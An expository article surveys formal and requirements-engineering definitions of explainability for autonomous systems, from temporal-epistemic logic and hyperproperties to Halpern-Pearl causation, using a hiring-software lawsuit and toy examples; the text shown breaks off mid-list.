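# Formal definitions of explanation and explainability for autonomous agents

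## What does it mean for explainability to be a property of a system?

A system has the property of explainability if the people who deal with it can get an explanation of its behaviour whenever they need one. Interest in explainability has grown with autonomous systems, which are software and machines that choose their actions without a person approving each choice, such as self-driving cars, delivery robots and programs that screen job applications. Philosophers were arguing about what counts as an explanation long before such systems existed, and computer scientists have since turned several of their answers into mathematical definitions. Precise definitions of explainability are newer and much rarer. They matter mainly to engineers, because once a definition is exact enough, a program can check a design for explainability, much as existing tools check that railway signals never send two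 trains onto the same track.

A lawsuit from January 2026 illustrates what can go wrong when a system lacks explainability. Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, whose software screens candidates for large employers. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) alleges that the software scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their likelihood of success, that employers often discard low scorers before a person sees the application, and that applicants can neither see nor correct the report on them. Eightfold denies wrongdoing, though nobody disputes the score itself. The company told Kulp (2026), in *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool*, that it does not scrape social media and uses only data that candidates share or customers provide. By April the case had reached a federal court in California, according to Akin Gump's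 *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

The suit is based on a 1970 consumer-reporting law, and a court may decide it without using the word "explainable". But Kistler's complaint, which the National Law Review quotes from the New York Times, is about explanation: "they're not giving me any feedback, so I can't address the issues." A designer can decide, before the first application arrives, whether rejected applicants will be able to find out what would have changed the outcome.

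### An explanation, its presentation, and the system behind it

Suppose a recruiter tells one rejected applicant that the employer wanted a certificate she had not listed. She now has an explanation. The rejection is the *explanandum*, the thing that needs explaining. The missing certificate is the *explanans*, the content that accounts for it, and the applicant is the *addressee*. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) brought the first two terms into common use. It treated both as made up of sentences, so the explanandum was the sentence describing a phenomenon, not the phenomenon itself. Writers on autonomous systems mostly use "explanandum" for the event or decision itself, but they return to the stricter usage when a tool has to do the checking, because the tool needs the event written as a formula.

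The phone call does not change the hiring system, and the next applicant with the same gap in her application gets no call and learns nothing. Better presentation would not help her either, because a score of 2 out of 5 on a colour-coded dial is easy to read but gives her no idea what to change. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines comprehensibility as a system's ability to present information in a form that people can understand, and explainability as its ability to provide information that helps a person understand the system. The paper also notes that one system can explain another. In its running example, a smart-home app explains the behaviour of a coffee machine. An employer's application portal could likewise explain a vendor's score.

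The idea of explanation as a standing ability goes back at least to *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (2017), in which Langley, Meadows and colleagues gave the name "explainable agency" to an autonomous agent's general ability to explain its decisions and the reasoning behind them. They wanted such an agent to explain the choices it made while planning, what it then did, and any departure from the plan, all in concepts familiar to people.

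Langley and colleagues described a design goal for robots and software agents. In *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner and Siber (2025) define explainability as a property that is either true or false of a system. They ask which conditions the whole system must meet so that an explanation is available to an agent whenever that agent needs one, and they set aside what makes an individual explanation valid. ("Agent" here covers anyone or anything that interacts with the system, so the job applicant is an agent too.) Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber (2025) explain in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements* that an engineer writing such a requirement has to specify what needs explaining, what sort of explanans is acceptable, when it is due and to whom. These choices vary with the application, and Finkbeiner and Siber hold that no single definition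 of explainability is correct for all applications. Some definitions, for instance, depend entirely on what a particular audience comes to understand. The formal approach offers a common language for stating the alternatives, and most of that language is older than the interest in explainability.

### Systems and their traces

The starting point is a *transition system*, which consists of a set of states, including one or more initial states, the possible moves from each state, and labels that record which basic facts are true as the system runs. A *trace* is one complete run, written as the sequence of facts true at each step. Logicians usually treat traces as infinite, so a system that has finished its work idles forever.

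A toy screening program runs in two steps. At step 1 someone applies, with or without a certificate, and the employer may or may not have a hiring freeze. At step 2 the program makes an offer if the applicant has listed a certificate and there is no freeze, and otherwise it rejects the applicant. This system has four traces.

| Trace | Facts at step 1 | Facts at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | apply | reject |
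| B | apply, certificate | offer |
| C | apply, freeze | reject |
| D | apply, certificate, freeze | reject |

Temporal operators turn facts about single steps into statements about runs. "Always φ", written □φ, is true at a step if φ holds at that step and at every later one. "Eventually φ", written ◇φ, is true at a step if φ holds at that step or at some later one. At the start of the traces, "eventually offer" is true on B and false on the other three. "Once φ" is true at a step if φ holds at that step or held at some earlier one. At step 2, "once certificate" is true on B and D and false on A and C. Backward-looking operators such as "once" add no expressive power to the basic temporal logic, but they make requirements about explanation easier to read, because what explains an event usually happens before it.

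A system satisfies a temporal formula if the formula is true at the start of each of its traces. The toy program satisfies "always, if there is an offer, then once certificate". It fails "eventually offer" because trace A contains no offer.

### What the applicant knows

The applicant in trace A sees her application and the answer, but not whether there was a freeze. Trace C would have looked the same to her, so she cannot tell which of the two she is in.

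The *knowledge operator* formalizes this. For an agent $a$ and any statement $\varphi$, $K_a\varphi$ ("$a$ knows that $\varphi$") is true at step $i$ of a trace if $\varphi$ is true at step $i$ of every trace on which $a$ has made the same observations up to that step. At step 2 of trace A, the applicant knows that she was rejected, because the program rejects her on both A and C. She does not know that there was no freeze, because there was one on C.

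In trace D, the applicant listed a certificate and the program still rejected her. Nobody tells her about the freeze, but by the definition she knows there was one, because no other trace matches what she has seen. Under $K_a$, she knows everything that follows from her observations and the full list of possible traces. The definition also assumes that she remembers every observation and can count the steps. Real applicants know much less about the software that screens them and do not always draw the inferences they could, so $K_a$ is best read as describing the information available to an agent. A system can therefore satisfy every requirement of this kind and still present the information badly.

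### What would have happened

The applicant can know that she was rejected without knowing why. She wants to know something more like whether she would have received an offer with a certificate.

The "if ... then" of ordinary logic doesn't work for this purpose. In that logic, "if she listed a certificate, she got an offer" is true on every trace where she listed no certificate, whatever the program would have done with one. It is true on trace C, even though the freeze would have prevented an offer anyway. A *counterfactual* has to be evaluated on traces other than the actual one, and it is difficult to specify which.

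Finkbeiner and Siber adopt an answer that the philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1973. "If φ had been true, ψ would have been true" holds if ψ is true in the alternatives that make φ true and otherwise resemble the actual situation as closely as possible. For traces, Finkbeiner and Siber count one alternative as at least as close as another if every change it makes to the actual trace also occurs in the other. The alternatives to trace A with a certificate are B and D. B adds only the certificate, whereas D also adds a freeze, so B is closer. B contains an offer, so the counterfactual is true on A. The freeze is already in force in C, so the closest alternative with a certificate is D. D ends in rejection, so the counterfactual is false on C.

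The verdict depends on which changes the measure of closeness counts. The comparison above counted changes to the application and to the freeze but ignored changes to the answer. If it had also counted the answer, D would no longer have been further from A than B is, because D keeps the rejection, and the verdict would have become unclear. Finkbeiner and Siber let the engineer choose the measure, and they allow a different one for each agent, since agents may differ in how they think the system works.

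Several alternatives can be equally close, or not comparable at all. "Would" then requires the consequence to hold in all of the closest alternatives, while the weaker "might" requires it in at least one. There may also be no closest alternative. If a server sends a signal at every step forever, we can ask what would have happened had it at some point stopped for good. Stopping after a hundred steps is a smaller departure than stopping after ten, stopping after a thousand is smaller still, and so on without end. Lewis's full definition handles this case by requiring that there be some alternative where the antecedent is true, such that the consequence holds there and in every closer alternative where the antecedent is true.

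In a simple counterfactual analysis of causation, the missing certificate caused the rejection just because she would have got the offer with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this analysis as the main starting point for much of the literature on causation, but adds that philosophers now generally find it inadequate. More refined notions of cause still rest on counterfactual reasoning, so the operator remains useful whichever of them an engineer prefers.

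### Why "she knows why" is about several traces

With these operators a small explainability requirement fits on one line. Write χ for the counterfactual "had she once listed a certificate, there would have been an offer". The requirement is:

$$\Box\,\big(\textit{reject} \to (K_a\,\chi \;\lor\; K_a\,\neg\chi)\big)$$

The property holds if, whenever the program rejects the applicant, she knows whether a certificate would have changed the answer. The explanandum is the rejection, the explanans concerns the certificate, the addressee is the applicant, and she must have the information at the moment of rejection.

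The toy program fails this requirement because the counterfactual is true on trace A and false on trace C, and the applicant cannot tell the two traces apart. The program would meet the requirement if the rejection letter mentioned the freeze whenever there is one. This changes what the applicant observes but not how the program decides any application. She can then tell A from C, and on each trace she knows whether the counterfactual is true. On C, she knows that a certificate would not have helped, so she can avoid spending money on one.

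Two variants of the original program, with its uninformative letter, satisfy the requirement. In one, the employer never freezes hiring, so only traces A and B are possible, and a rejected applicant knows that the certificate was the problem. In the other, the employer has a permanent freeze, so only traces C and D are possible, and a rejected applicant knows that the certificate was not the problem. A system with all four traces fails the requirement, although each trace belongs to a variant that satisfies it.

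The requirement about the applicant's knowledge is a *hyperproperty*, a property that relates several traces of a system, because its truth on trace A depends on whether trace C is possible. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term in 2008 in work on computer security. An ordinary safety requirement, such as "The program never sends an offer and a rejection at the same step", is a *trace property*: an inspector can judge each run by itself, and the system passes if all its runs pass. Combining two systems that satisfy a trace property therefore always gives a third that satisfies it, but this does not hold for the knowledge requirement. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) lists knowledge, information flow and robustness among the concepts that cannot be judged from individual executions. Finkbeiner and Siber give a larger hiring model in which the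 same run meets an explainability requirement in one version of the system and violates it in another.

Auditors therefore cannot establish that applicants know why they were rejected just by reading the full log of every rejected application, one at a time. For each log, they also have to ask which other runs would have looked the same to the applicant, and some of those runs may never have occurred.

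In security, confidentiality requires that some agent not learn something, and researchers had built logics and algorithms for such requirements well before anyone applied them to explanations. Finkbeiner and Siber describe explainability as an intended flow of information about counterfactual dependencies, so they can reuse much of these logics and algorithms to require that an agent learn something, rather than to prevent it from learning.

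### What a check involves

*Model checking* automates what the last few paragraphs did by hand. An engineer supplies a model of the system, which for this purpose includes a record of what each agent can observe, and a formula that expresses the requirement. An algorithm then decides whether the model satisfies the formula. If it does not, the engineer wants a *counterexample*. For a trace property, one bad run is enough. For the requirement above, the useful counterexample is a pair of traces. The program rejects the applicant on trace A, and she cannot rule out trace C, on which the answer to her question is different. The pair also suggests the repair, since it shows which fact she would need to see.

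It is not obvious that such an algorithm exists when knowledge, time and counterfactuals can be nested inside one another. Finkbeiner and Siber proved that the problem is decidable for their logic when the model has finitely many states, meaning that some procedure always ends with a correct yes or no. Finkbeiner and colleagues gave an algorithm for a related logic that can express causes directly, and built a prototype.

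A verdict of this kind is about the model, and it applies to the deployed system only as far as the model is accurate, which is a demanding condition for autonomous systems. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists formal modelling as a recognised way to produce safety evidence, but warns that existing modelling languages were designed for hardware and conventional software and express too little of what autonomous systems do. Explainability is also a non-functional requirement, meaning that it concerns how a system behaves and not which tasks it performs. The paper adds that many such requirements are hard to verify formally unless engineers formulate them with later analysis in mind.

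The Eightfold case shows that a proof of explainability can depend on which data the model includes. The plaintiffs allege that the software draws on social media profiles, location data and device activity, while the company says that it uses what candidates and customers provide. A modeller who believed the company would leave out the other data, and might correctly prove that, in the model, a rejected applicant can always work out what counted against her. If the plaintiffs are right, the real software has runs that the model lacks. Some of these may look the same to the applicant as her own run but have a different explanation, in which case the proof does not apply to her.

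## Can explainability be defined by who must understand what?

The knowledge operator describes what an applicant could work out from her observations, even if she never does. Requirements engineers, who specify what software must do before anyone builds it, usually define an explanation as something that makes a person actually understand. The survey *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) found "understand" and "user" among the words that recur across published definitions of both explanation and explainability.

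Several of these definitions trace back to a January 2019 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer-science centre in Germany. Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel (2019), in *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*, report that participants had trouble comparing their work because they used "explainability" in different senses. One working group drafted a common characterization, which two of its members, Bohlender and Köhl (2019), set out in full in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*.

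### One accident, two representations

Their example is a car's navigation system that plans the fastest route home. The route leaves the freeway for a slower road and rejoins it at the next entrance, and the driver wonders why. The system chose this route because a traffic message service reported an accident on the freeway. An engineer could find the accident in the raw message log, but the log is too long and technical for the average driver. For the driver, a symbol on the map at the site of the accident might be enough.

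The log and the symbol carry the same information in different representations. Bohlender and Köhl define an explanation as a representation, and they make its success depend on the audience. For a representation E, an explanandum X and a target group G:

$$E \text{ explains } X \text{ to } G \iff \text{processing } E \text{ makes every representative of } G \text{ understand } X$$

A system is then explainable by means M, with respect to X and G, if and only if M can produce such an E. If M is the system itself, the system is self-explainable. The log therefore explains the detour to engineers but not to drivers, and whether the navigation system is explainable depends on the choice of X and G.

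A "representative" has the knowledge and abilities typical of the group, so the symbol is still an explanation for drivers even if one driver has never learned to read a map. But someone has to decide what is typical. For example, a spoken message explains the detour to drivers in general only if hearing counts as typical.

E must also represent information, which in Bohlender and Köhl's sense cannot be false. The log carries information about the accident because it would have been different if there had been no accident. If the system instead showed an accident symbol at every detour, whatever the reason, the driver would feel that she understood but would often be wrong.

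The means M can be a person, another program or the system itself, and it only has to be able to produce an explanation. A manual fits the definition, with the engineers who wrote it as M. The recruiter who phoned one rejected applicant about a missing certificate also counts as M. The hiring system is explainable by that recruiter for any applicant she could call, even if she never calls anyone again. Bohlender and Köhl noticed that the definition doesn't require M to deliver explanations on demand, and left that requirement for a later version. The formal requirement on the toy hiring program was stricter, because the applicant had to have the information at the moment of each rejection.

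### How much understanding, and relative to what?

Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019) wrote *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* as a step toward certifying software as explainable. Their definition adds a context and an aspect. The context can determine whether E works at all, since a paragraph of text may explain the detour to someone at a desk but not to a driver with two seconds left before the exit. The aspect specifies what about the detour needs explaining. A driver may be puzzled because it leaves the freeway or because it passes a school, and the accident symbol explains only why it leaves the freeway. Most later authors include the aspect in the explanandum, which loses nothing as long as the explanandum is specific.

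Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2022), in *Explainable software systems*, built their definition from a literature review and a workshop with philosophers and psychologists. They call a system explainable with respect to an aspect X, for an addressee A in a context C, exactly when some explainer, by giving A information, enables A to understand X in C. Because they replaced the target group with a single addressee, each addressee can receive different information, whereas Bohlender and Köhl's definition requires one representation to work for every representative of the group. For example, a driverless taxi that explains its route by voice to blind passengers and on a screen to deaf ones is explainable to each passenger, although neither the voice nor the screen alone would explain the route to a group that includes both.

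The explainer in this definition can again be a person. Chazette and colleagues describe a hospital patient who cannot interpret a diagnosis system's output on a dashboard until a physician explains it. The system is explainable to the patient under the definition, but Chazette and colleagues prefer a stricter reading for systems that should explain themselves. If patients are the intended audience, such a system must explain itself to them without the physician. An engineer who writes this kind of requirement should specify which explainers count, because otherwise one helpful expert is enough to make almost any system explainable.

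The verb also changed over the years. According to Leue and colleagues, Bohlender and Köhl wrote "makes", Chazette and colleagues wrote "enables", and Chazette's 2023 doctoral thesis has "contributes to". Leue and colleagues adopted "contributes to", the weakest of the three, because explaining is usually an exchange in which no single message is enough on its own. That seems right about conversations, but the weaker verb makes the requirement very easy to meet. The message "traffic conditions have changed" contributes to the driver's understanding even though it leaves her almost as puzzled as before.

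A definition can restore a standard by saying what the understanding is for. Schwammberger, Mirandola and Wenninghoff added an explainability goal in 2024, in a definition that Leue and colleagues quote. If the driver's goal is to decide whether to follow the suggested route, she needs to know about the accident but not how the system weighs one road against another. An engineer looking for a bug needs to know both. For machine-learning models, *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) similarly defines an explanation relative to an audience, a language and a purpose. It calls a model explainable if some explanation is accurate to the model, uses a language that the audience understands and meets the purpose.

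Leue and colleagues also write the distinction between the explaining system (the smart-home app) and the explained system (the coffee machine) into the definition, and give each its own context. In their example, Bob tries several times to order a coffee and gives up. Later he gets a phone notification that the machine was still cleaning itself. The failed order and the notification involve different systems, places and times, and the definition can now express that the explanation came after the event. For the navigation system, a useful requirement would be that the explanation come before the exit. However, Leue and colleagues use "explainable" inconsistently. Their formal definition of an "explainable system" describes the explaining system, here the phone app, but their list of requirements applies "explainable" to the coffee machine. A standard would have to pick one, and the coffee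 machine is the better choice because it is what Bob fails to understand.

### Levels and a threshold

Bersani, Camilli and colleagues (2023), in *A Conceptual Framework for Explainability Requirements in Software-Intensive Systems*, tried to make explainability a matter of degree. In their example, a robot and a nurse on a hospital ward compete for the same medical kit. If the robot is almost certain to get there first, the nurse would like to know why, to be able to stop competing for the kit next time and do something more urgent.

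The framework has four levels. At level 1 the system takes no account of what needs explaining. At level 2 it measures factors that might matter, such as the robot's speed, its battery charge and where each of them started. At level 3 it explains a single outcome as the sum of the effects of these factors. At level 4 it shows how the outcome varies on average as the factors change. These levels describe what the system computes and say little about whether the nurse understands it, so Bersani and colleagues add a quality requirement:

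$$Q_E(M) \geq \varepsilon$$

Here $Q_E$ scores the explanations that M produces, and the person who needs them chooses the threshold ε. The paper suggests two scores. The nurse could rate a sample of explanations from 1 to 5, with a required average of 4. Or several explainer programs could explain the same situation, and one minus the variance of their explanations would have to be above 0.9.

Neither score measures understanding. A nurse can give a 5 to an explanation that sounds convincing but is wrong. The variance does not involve the nurse, and explainers that all learned from the same faulty battery readings could agree perfectly on the wrong factor. The threshold makes the requirement testable, but what the test measures depends on the choice of $Q_E$.

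Leue and colleagues dealt with wrong explanations by changing the definition. In their final version, an explanation consists of "provably correct" information that "measurably" contributes to a representative's understanding. A passenger who heard about the accident on the radio can tell the driver why the route left the freeway, and the driver will understand, but the remark is not provably correct because nobody has deduced it from a verified model. Leue and colleagues concede that something can be an explanation without provable correctness or measurable help. They include both requirements because explanations based on false information defeat the purpose, and because they hope to prepare the kind of standard that the EU AI Act and the IEEE 7001 transparency standard call for.

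| Definition | What the explanation must do | Relative to | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bohlender and Köhl | make representatives understand | explanandum, group | starting point |
| Köhl and colleagues | make representatives understand | explanandum, aspect, group, context | adds context and aspect |
| Chazette and colleagues | enable the addressee to understand | aspect, addressee, context | drops the group |
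| Chazette's thesis | contribute to understanding | explanandum, addressee, context | drops full understanding |
| Bersani and colleagues | make the explanandum interpretable | explanandum, group, context | adds levels and a threshold |
| Schwammberger, Mirandola and Wenninghoff | make the explanandum understandable | explanandum, group, goal, context | adds a goal |
| Leue and colleagues, first version | contribute to understanding | explanandum, group, goal, two contexts | separates two systems, adds timing |
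| Leue and colleagues, final version | contribute measurably, with provably correct information | as in the first version | adds correctness and measurement |

### Which parts can a tool check?

The words "correct" and "good" in the final version require different kinds of evidence. Schwammberger had already defined them separately in *From Explanation Correctness to Explanation Goodness*. An explanation in a machine-readable internal format is *correct* if a tool can deduce it for the given explanandum from provably correct models of the system and its environment. An explanation is *good* if it stems from a correct one and measurably helps the recipients understand.

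Her example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose explanation model is a tree that links each action to possible reasons. One path through the tree amounts to "the robot braked because there was an obstacle in the way and a sensor was obscured". Formal verification can check whether this explanation follows from the models, but a user study is needed to find out whether the owner understands more after reading it.

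A statement can follow from the models without being the reason for an action. For example, the models also imply that the robot has wheels, but that doesn't explain why it brakes on any occasion. The "because" in the tree has to come from an analysis of causes, which the definition of correctness presupposes. Requiring the models to be provably correct is also problematic. Schwammberger's environment models include models of human behaviour, and Leue and colleagues accept that a model of the surroundings always idealizes and that its complete correctness is therefore a problem.

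A tool can also check whether an explanation arrives. *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer et al., 2019) proposed an architecture for this called MAB-EX (Monitor, Analyze, Build, Explain). Suppose roadworks narrow a street and a controller tells a car to stop, although the driver sees a free road ahead.

1. The *Monitor* phase records the car's position and the controller's refusal.
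2. The *Analyze* phase recognizes that this is a situation that needs explaining, either because the driver asks or because the behaviour is likely to surprise her.
3. The *Build* phase consults an explanation model and finds the reasons: a car is coming the other way through the narrow section, and an emergency vehicle has registered behind it.
4. The *Explain* phase uses a model of the recipient to turn these reasons into a message for a driver and not, say, for an engineer.

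"Whenever the controller refuses entry, a message appears within two seconds" is an ordinary trace property, so a model checker can verify it one run at a time. The same goes for a requirement that the means M always produce some output when X occurs. A tool can compare the reasons found in the Build phase with the system model, but it can't establish that the model of the recipient resembles real drivers. MAB-EX also can't at first explain events that its designers did not foresee. If the car makes an emergency manoeuvre that is missing from the explanation model, the driver gets no explanation until someone, or a learning component, extends the model.

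Much of this is still planned. Schwammberger describes her framework for extracting explanation models as conceptual so far, with example applications to a driving controller and digital twins (software replicas of physical systems).

### Does "understanding" only rename the problem?

Bohlender and Köhl anticipated the objection that they have swapped one obscure word for another. They admit that the difficulty moves from "explanation" to "understanding", but they consider this progress because computer scientists have an intuition of what it is to understand a system, and psychologists have long studied understanding. Greenyer and colleagues add in their seminar report that what it means for a person to understand something is not primarily a question for computer scientists, and that a definition should show where they need help instead of guessing the answer.

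This is a convincing argument for dividing up the work, but a weaker answer to an engineer who has to decide by a deadline whether a system passes. Bohlender and Köhl also write that when we are the target group, we are the authority on what makes us understand, yet they insist that merely thinking one understands is not enough. These claims are consistent only if the group may choose the test but its members may not grade their own answers.

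They suggest testing whether an engineer can find and fix a bug after reading an explanation of it. But they point out that she could pass without understanding anything if someone gave her the fix.

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, develop the idea behind such tests and argue that understanding is best conceived in terms of human abilities. Leue and colleagues turn this into a condition: a representative understands an explanandum if and only if she has at least one of the abilities related to understanding, which range from recognizing something to designing it. In the detour example, the driver might recognize that the symbol marks an accident, predict that the route would stay on the freeway once the accident cleared, or judge whether the detour is worth taking. An examiner can set a task to test each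 ability. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) makes the same comparison with school tests and exams.

Requiring only "one or several" abilities is too weak, however, because a driver who recognizes the accident symbol but has no idea that it affected the route would count as understanding the detour. The requirement has to name the ability, and the goal of the explanation can guide the choice. The bug example also suggests testing the ability on a new case, such as a related bug with no fix supplied. With both changes, "understands" becomes something like "can predict the route if the accident clears". The objection still stands, since two engineers may choose different abilities and reach opposite verdicts on the same system, but they can now write down what they disagree about and negotiate it.

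Other definitions do not refer to a human subject. *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (2021) defines explainability as the potential of information to be used for explaining, whether or not anyone uses it that way. On that view, even the raw message log has some explainability. In *Agent-Based Explanations in AI*, Ciatto, Schumacher and colleagues define explaining as producing an object that is more interpretable to a given agent than the original was. This definition ranks the map symbol above the log for drivers without assigning a number to either. But because it only compares the two, the higher-ranked one may still be hard to interpret.

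A stand-in that a tool could check appears in Dominik and Drechsler (2026), in *Behavior-Driven Explainability*. The addressee A has a model $M_A$ of how the system behaves and a set of beliefs $B_A$ about the situation. In the letters used above, E explains X to A if adding E makes X follow:

$$M_A,\, B_A + E \models X$$

The driver's model might be "the system always picks the fastest route", and E might be "an accident has slowed the freeway to walking pace". If she also believes that the slower road is clear, together these imply the detour. A program can verify that inference, given $M_A$ and $B_A$. We would have to study actual drivers to find out whether they have that model and whether they draw the conclusion at 100 km/h.

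### What have user studies measured?

*From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026), a guideline for writing explainability requirements, notes that such a requirement must state who needs the explanation, in what context and form, at what level of detail, and with what acceptance criteria. For the detour, an engineer might write, with numbers chosen only for illustration: "If the route leaves the freeway because of a reported accident, the map shows the accident at least 500 metres before the exit. After seeing the screen for three seconds, nine out of ten licensed drivers can say what would have kept the route on the freeway." A model checker can verify the first sentence, but the second has to be tested with drivers.

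Experiments of the second kind are less common than the definitions might suggest. In *Requirements on Explanations*, Chazette, Klös and colleagues added explanations to an existing navigation system and tested their effect. People used the system more often, accepted it more readily and were more satisfied with it. These outcomes benefit the manufacturer, but they don't show that people understood the system better. The literature review by Chazette and colleagues lists 57 qualities of a system that explanations might affect. One is how effectively people use the system, which can suffer when explanations lead them to agree with incorrect suggestions, so acceptance should be kept separate from understanding. *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems*, an online survey with 84 participants, covers which explanations people need. This helps an engineer choose X and G but does not test any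 E.

The evidence that most closely matches the definitions comes from autonomous underwater vehicles. Blumreiter and colleagues describe earlier work in which operators could question a software agent about what the vehicles were doing. The agent's answers gave the operators more accurate mental models of what the vehicles were doing, why they were doing it, and how they work. This is evidence of understanding, at least for trained operators who can ask follow-up questions. For explanations in general, Schwammberger cites an extensive literature review that found empirical evidence of goodness lacking. The final definition by Leue and colleagues does not provide that evidence, because they tested their requirements on two invented traffic scenarios, without participants whose understanding could be measured.

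## When does citing a cause explain what an agent did?

Most formal work uses causes to turn the "because" in an explanation into something a tool can check. Lawyers have long used the *but-for test*, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A.

In the toy hiring program, the missing certificate passes the but-for test on trace A. On trace C, where there was also a freeze, neither having a certificate nor lifting the freeze would have led to an offer on its own, so neither fact passes, although the rejection clearly had a cause. This problem is common in safety-critical machines because engineers deliberately build in redundancy. If two sensors can each stop a robot arm and both fire, neither passes the test.

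### Structural causal models

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, distinguishes general causal claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from claims about a particular case, such as "the faulty brakes caused this accident". Claims of the second kind describe *actual causation*, which is what people are asking about when they ask why an agent did something.

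A *structural causal model* describes a situation with variables and equations. *Exogenous* variables stand for background factors that the model takes as given. Each *endogenous* variable gets its value from an equation. For the hiring program, let C = 1 if the applicant listed a certificate, F = 1 if there was a freeze, and R = 1 if the program rejected her. Background factors set C and F, and the remaining equation is:

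$$R = \max(1 - C,\; F)$$

A *context* is a choice of values for the background factors. If no variable influences itself through the others, the context determines the values of all the other variables. The contexts of traces A and C differ only in F, which is 0 in A and 1 in C.

An *intervention* replaces one variable's equation with a constant and recomputes whatever depends on it. The formula $[C \leftarrow 1](R = 0)$ means that the applicant would have avoided rejection if she had listed a certificate. It is true in context A and false in context C. The equations also have a direction, so the rejection is never a cause of the missing certificate in this model. If a recruiter overrides the program and sets R to 0, the applicant does not gain a certificate.

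### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Most people say that her throw was the cause, but it fails the but-for test because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if hers had not.

A model with only three variables (Suzy throws, Billy throws, the bottle shatters) can't distinguish Suzy's role from Billy's, because it has the same structure as trace C. Halpern and Judea Pearl therefore added two variables, SH for "Suzy's rock hits" and BH for "Billy's rock hits". Suzy's rock hits if she throws. Billy's hits if he throws and Suzy's does not hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

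Their definition has three conditions. A fact, or a conjunction of facts, $X = x$ is an actual cause of an outcome φ in a model M and context u if:

1. *Truth*: $X = x$ and φ both happened.
2. *Dependence*: φ would not have happened if X had been different, possibly with some other variables held fixed.
3. *Minimality*: no smaller part of $X = x$ meets the first two conditions. Otherwise "he dropped a lit cigarette and sneezed" would be a cause of a forest fire.

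The versions of the definition differ in what "held fixed" allows. In the 2015 version, the other variables W may only keep the values w that they actually had:

$$(M, u) \models [X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w]\,\neg\varphi$$

Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle, so we may hold BH, the variable for whether it hits, at 0. If Suzy then does not throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because whichever variables we hold at their actual values, Suzy's rock still hits and the bottle shatters even if he does not throw.

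The 2005 version lets the variables in W take values they did not actually have. Suzy's throw qualifies as a cause because, if Billy had not thrown, the bottle would have shattered if and only if Suzy threw. Swapping the names in this argument would make Billy's throw a cause too, so the 2005 version adds a sufficiency condition. With X at its actual value, φ must still happen when any subset of W takes the new values and any of the remaining variables return to their actual ones. Billy's throw fails this condition because the bottle stays whole if Suzy doesn't throw, Billy does, and BH returns to its actual value of 0.

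Both versions give the same result for Suzy and Billy, and for any single fact that passes the but-for test. They differ on trace C, where the missing certificate and the freeze are each a cause under the 2005 version, but only parts of a single cause under the 2015 version. They also differ on precautions that turned out to be unnecessary. Halpern's example is a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a cup of coffee that nobody poisoned. A similar case for an autonomous system is a car with automatic emergency braking that drives down an empty street. Under the 2005 version, the braking system is a cause of the safe arrival, because it would have mattered if a pedestrian had stepped out. Under the 2015 version, it isn't a cause by itself, which seems right.

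| | 2005 version | 2015 version |
|---|---|---|
| Values allowed for other variables | any | only the actual ones |
| Separate sufficiency condition | yes | no, it follows from the rest |
| Bottle | Suzy's throw | Suzy's throw |
| Trace C | each fact is a cause | both facts together are the cause |
| Emergency braking, empty street | a cause | part of a cause, with the empty street |

Causes are also easier to check under the 2015 version. Halpern proved that checking a single-fact cause is NP-complete, or about as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. In general, checking a proposed cause is one level lower in the standard hierarchy of hard problems than it is under the 2005 version.

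If the question is only what guarantees the outcome, either child's throw is enough, so *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (Frenkel and Rutman Moshe, 2026) counts each throw as a minimal *sufficient reason*. Sufficient reasons have their own literature.

### From a cause to an explanation

A cause depends on the facts, but whether citing it explains anything depends also on the listener. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, define an explanation as a fact that the listener does not yet know for certain but that, if true, would be a cause of the explanandum. They represent what she knows by the set K of contexts that she considers possible. In the basic definition she already knows the equations, and $X = x$ explains φ relative to K if:

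1. φ is true in every context in K. She takes it as established that the event happened.
2. In every context in K where $X = x$ is true, it is a *sufficient cause* of φ, which means that it meets the truth and dependence conditions but may include irrelevant facts.
3. No smaller part of $X = x$ meets condition 2.
4. $X = x$ is false in some context in K and true in another. She considers it possible but does not know it.

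Suppose two arsonists each drop a match in a forest, and the forest burns down only because both did. Each match is a cause. But if the listener thinks lightning might have started the fire, "the first arsonist dropped a match" does not explain the fire to her. In one of the contexts she considers possible, he acted alone and lightning burned the forest down, so condition 2 fails. "Both arsonists dropped matches" does explain the fire. If she knows that these two arsonists are the only possible source of a fire, she can already infer that both dropped matches, so there is nothing left to explain.

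Condition 4 rules out causes that the listener already knows. Halpern and Pearl borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in which someone asks why Mr. Johansson has lung cancer. If she already knows that he worked with asbestos for years, telling her so explains nothing. But she may not know that asbestos causes lung cancer, so their general definition allows an explanation to include information about the equations as well. Likewise, a passenger who can see the plastic bag ahead may need to be told that the car brakes for plastic bags.

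The applicant on trace A is a harder case. She cannot distinguish trace A from trace C, so K contains the contexts of both. "Cause" here has its 2005 definition, which Halpern and Pearl use.

- "You had no certificate" fails condition 4, because she knows it.
- "There was no freeze" fails condition 2, because the absence of a freeze never causes a rejection.
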